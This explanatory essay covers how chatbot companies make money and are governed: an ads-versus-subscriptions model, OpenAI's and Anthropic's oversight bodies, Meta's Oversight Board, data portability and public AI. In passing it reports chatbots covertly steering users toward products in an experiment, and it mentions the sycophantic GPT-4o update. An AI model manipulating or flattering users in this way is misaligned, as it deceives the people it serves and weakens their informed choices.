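Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model how a chatbot company with no competitors would combine ads and subscriptions. For each plan, the company chooses the quality of the answers (q), the amount of advertising (α, from 0 to 1) and the price. Users differ in how much they value quality (θ, spread evenly from 0 to 1). A user's benefit is

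benefit = θ × q × (1 − δα) − price

Here δ is the share of the service's usefulness that the maximum amount of advertising destroys, for instance by steering recommendations or making people reluctant to share details. The company's profit from each user is

profit = price + λqα + r(α − α²/2) − q²/2

The last term is the cost of computing. The parameter r sets how much ads earn regardless of the service's quality, and λ sets how much more they earn when the service is better, perhaps because the company can match ads to the user's needs more accurately.

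Without ads, the company provides nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least. It could sell them a cheap plan, but customers on expensive plans would then switch to it unless the company cut its other prices. Ads change this decision only if advertisers pay more when the answers are better (λ above zero). Otherwise, the company will show these users ads but still have no reason to give them a useful service.

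The table applies the model with λ = 0.2, r = 0.15 and δ = 0.6.

| Users, from least to most interested in quality | What they get | Compared with a company that sells only subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Ads and no useful service | No change |
| Next 42% | A basic service with the maximum ads | Better off |
| Next 18% | A better service with some ads | Worse off |
| Top 15% | The best service, without ads | Same service, at a price 5% to 8% higher |

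Subscribers on ad-free plans pay more because the plans just below theirs have become worse. They are less tempted to downgrade, so the company can raise their price.

A cap on advertising makes the cheaper plans more pleasant but reduces the revenue that pays for them. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the maximum amount of advertising would destroy 90% of a service's usefulness. Users' total benefit is 0.032 with no cap, 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum, and 0.042 with a complete ban. In the case shown in the table, however, a very mild cap would leave users as a whole slightly worse off than no cap. A regulator would need to know how much ads damage the service and how much good answers raise the value of ads, and nobody has measured either reliably.

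The model also assumes that users know how much ads worsen each plan. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people didn't notice that a chatbot was steering them. Users who can't see the damage have less reason to pay to avoid it, so a real company might show more ads than the model predicts. The model's calculation of users' benefit leaves out harm to anyone else.

### OpenAI's foundation

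Whoever pays for a chatbot, someone has to decide whether a profitable product is safe enough to release. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The board had the legal power to remove him, but nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

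In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director. California and Delaware agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted several conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits, according to Delaware News (2025).

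Normally, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to stop a release. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not say whether it had ever held one up. Kolter said the committee's work includes chatbots' effects on mental health. The committee already existed when OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025.

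Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. Most of the foundation's other directors sit on both. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that people in that position would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The duty to ignore shareholders' interests applies only to safety and security, so the directors can take profit into account if they consider a change in ad targeting an ordinary business decision.

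OpenAI's outside investors can't appoint or remove directors. But in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says that OpenAI might ask the two states to loosen the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that criticised the reorganisation, still calls the result "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first plan.

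### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove only four of the company's seven directors. The trust has five seats, all for people with no financial interest in the company. One is empty, and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke holds another. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a product, they would have to rely on the directors they chose. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on releases.

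No public record shows that the trust or its directors have ever blocked a product. Amodei announced the six-week training delay himself, and outsiders don't know what part the board played.

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven co-founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that these votes also elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to a passage quoted by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The special share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the group that holds it for 90 days. Even then, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so new shareholders could not quickly replace the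 ones they elect, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

Anthropic's seven founders together own about a tenth of the company, judging by the share counts Lichtenberg gives, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A safeguard that lowered Anthropic's value by $10 billion would cost them about $1 billion now, but about $200 million after the gifts. They would then have less personal reason to reject the safeguard, though they would also lose less from a bad business decision.

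Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter think bodies like the trust can defeat their own purpose. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to stop sales through the company's Israeli licensee. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights. Before the share sale, Fried said he preferred Anthropic's design because a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, so the trustees would avoid provoking them. But trustees who back down whenever investors strongly object can't stop the most profitable products.

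Power over the trust seems to have shifted since then. Mowshowitz reads the stock market filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust's agreement was not public in early October, which made it hard for outsiders to work out how anyone could dissolve the trust.

### Zuckerberg and the Oversight Board

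Nobody inside Meta can outvote Mark Zuckerberg, because he holds shares with ten votes each. In 2025 these gave him about 61% of the votes, though he owned roughly 13% of the company. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed ending this arrangement, and he has defeated every proposal. But after shareholders sued over a plan to issue new non-voting shares, which would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his stock and keep control, Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, days before he was due to testify. Anthropic's founders now have much the same ability to give away stock and keep control.

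Zuckerberg accepted a fall in use when Facebook showed fewer viral videos, but in 2020 he would not launch a fix for hostile posts if it materially reduced interactions. An owner with a secure majority, such as Zuckerberg, can adopt an expensive safeguard more easily than a chief executive whom investors might dismiss, but only a government or a court can make that owner adopt one.

Meta gave up a little of this control in 2020, when its Oversight Board began to hear appeals. The outside experts on the board can order Meta to restore or remove particular posts, and Meta has promised to obey. Hitzig cites the board as a partial precedent for her own proposal but notes that critics doubt its effectiveness.

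A case from June 2025 shows how narrow this power is. The board ordered Meta to remove a post with a fake video of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoting an online game. It also said Meta was probably letting through a lot of scam content to avoid removing some genuine celebrity endorsements. Meta had to remove the post but didn't have to change how it searched for similar ones, because the board's advice on policy isn't binding. The board has no authority over launches, ranking or the ad auction, so it can't stop a profitable product. Investors have no say in its rulings, but it depends on Meta for long-term funding. Hitzig's board would need binding power over policy, which Meta chose to keep for itself.

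### Separating the ads from the assistant

Some critics want a separate company, not just a separate computer system, to run the ads. Their best argument is that hidden influence is hard to detect. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that labels don't show users whether a company has adjusted its answers to favour certain products. An assistant's owner would have less reason to make such adjustments if another company received the ad money.

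The main objection is that the ad company would still have to pay for access to the assistant's users. If it paid per click, the assistant's owner would gain from commercial conversations just as OpenAI does now. A flat yearly fee would avoid this for a while, but the next contract would probably depend on how many clicks the last one had produced.

Nobody has tried this with a major chatbot, and US courts have refused to break up Google. Web browsers offer a rough comparison. Mozilla gets most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Mozilla's browser, Firefox, but Mozilla doesn't run Google's ad business. Firefox began blocking many tracking cookies by default in 2019. Google planned to remove such cookies from its own browser, Chrome, but abandoned the plan in 2025. Britain's competition authority had worried that the change would hurt rival ad companies,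 so Google's ad revenue wasn't the only consideration. Mozilla's experience suggests that a company can take money from an advertising business and protect users from tracking, although Mozilla has come to depend on that money.

### Letting users move their data

Users could leave a careless company more easily if they could take their data with them. This would work better for chatbots than for social networks, because chatbot users don't need their friends to switch too. Anthropic's tool for importing memories is an early example, though the company has a commercial reason to help people switch.

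Europeans have had a legal right to a copy of their data since 2018, and since 2024 the EU has required the largest platforms to provide continuous access to it. A copy of old posts has done little to reduce Facebook's dominance, because it doesn't let people who leave stay in touch with friends who remain. Utah passed a law in 2025 that goes further, requiring social networks to let users share posts and contacts across services.

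The usual objection to letting users move their data between chatbots is privacy. Cambridge Analytica obtained its data through an app that could collect information about its users' Facebook friends, who had not agreed to this. A safer tool would move only what the user had written or saved, and would check who was receiving it. Easier switching could also weaken safeguards that users dislike, because a person annoyed by a chatbot's honesty could take their saved memories to one that flatters them.

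### Publicly funded AI

A public chatbot would not need to sell ads, gain market share or satisfy investors. It could serve people who can't pay, and regulators could compare its results with those of commercial products. For example, if it reduced sycophancy and was still useful, companies would find it harder to argue that this can't be done.

Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus in September 2025. They published its weights, training methods and code, so outsiders can examine it more thoroughly than ChatGPT. But it was well behind the leading commercial models at its release. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The group's report is due by January 2027.

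Cost is the main obstacle to matching the leading companies. Meta's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 alone was more than a quarter of what the Swiss federal government spends in a year. Governments could save money by funding free public access to open-weight models that companies have already trained, though they would inherit any weaknesses from that training. A government that controlled a popular chatbot might also be as tempted to steer voters as advertisers are to steer shoppers, so it would need to keep ministers from influencing the answers, much as public broadcasters try to protect their newsrooms.
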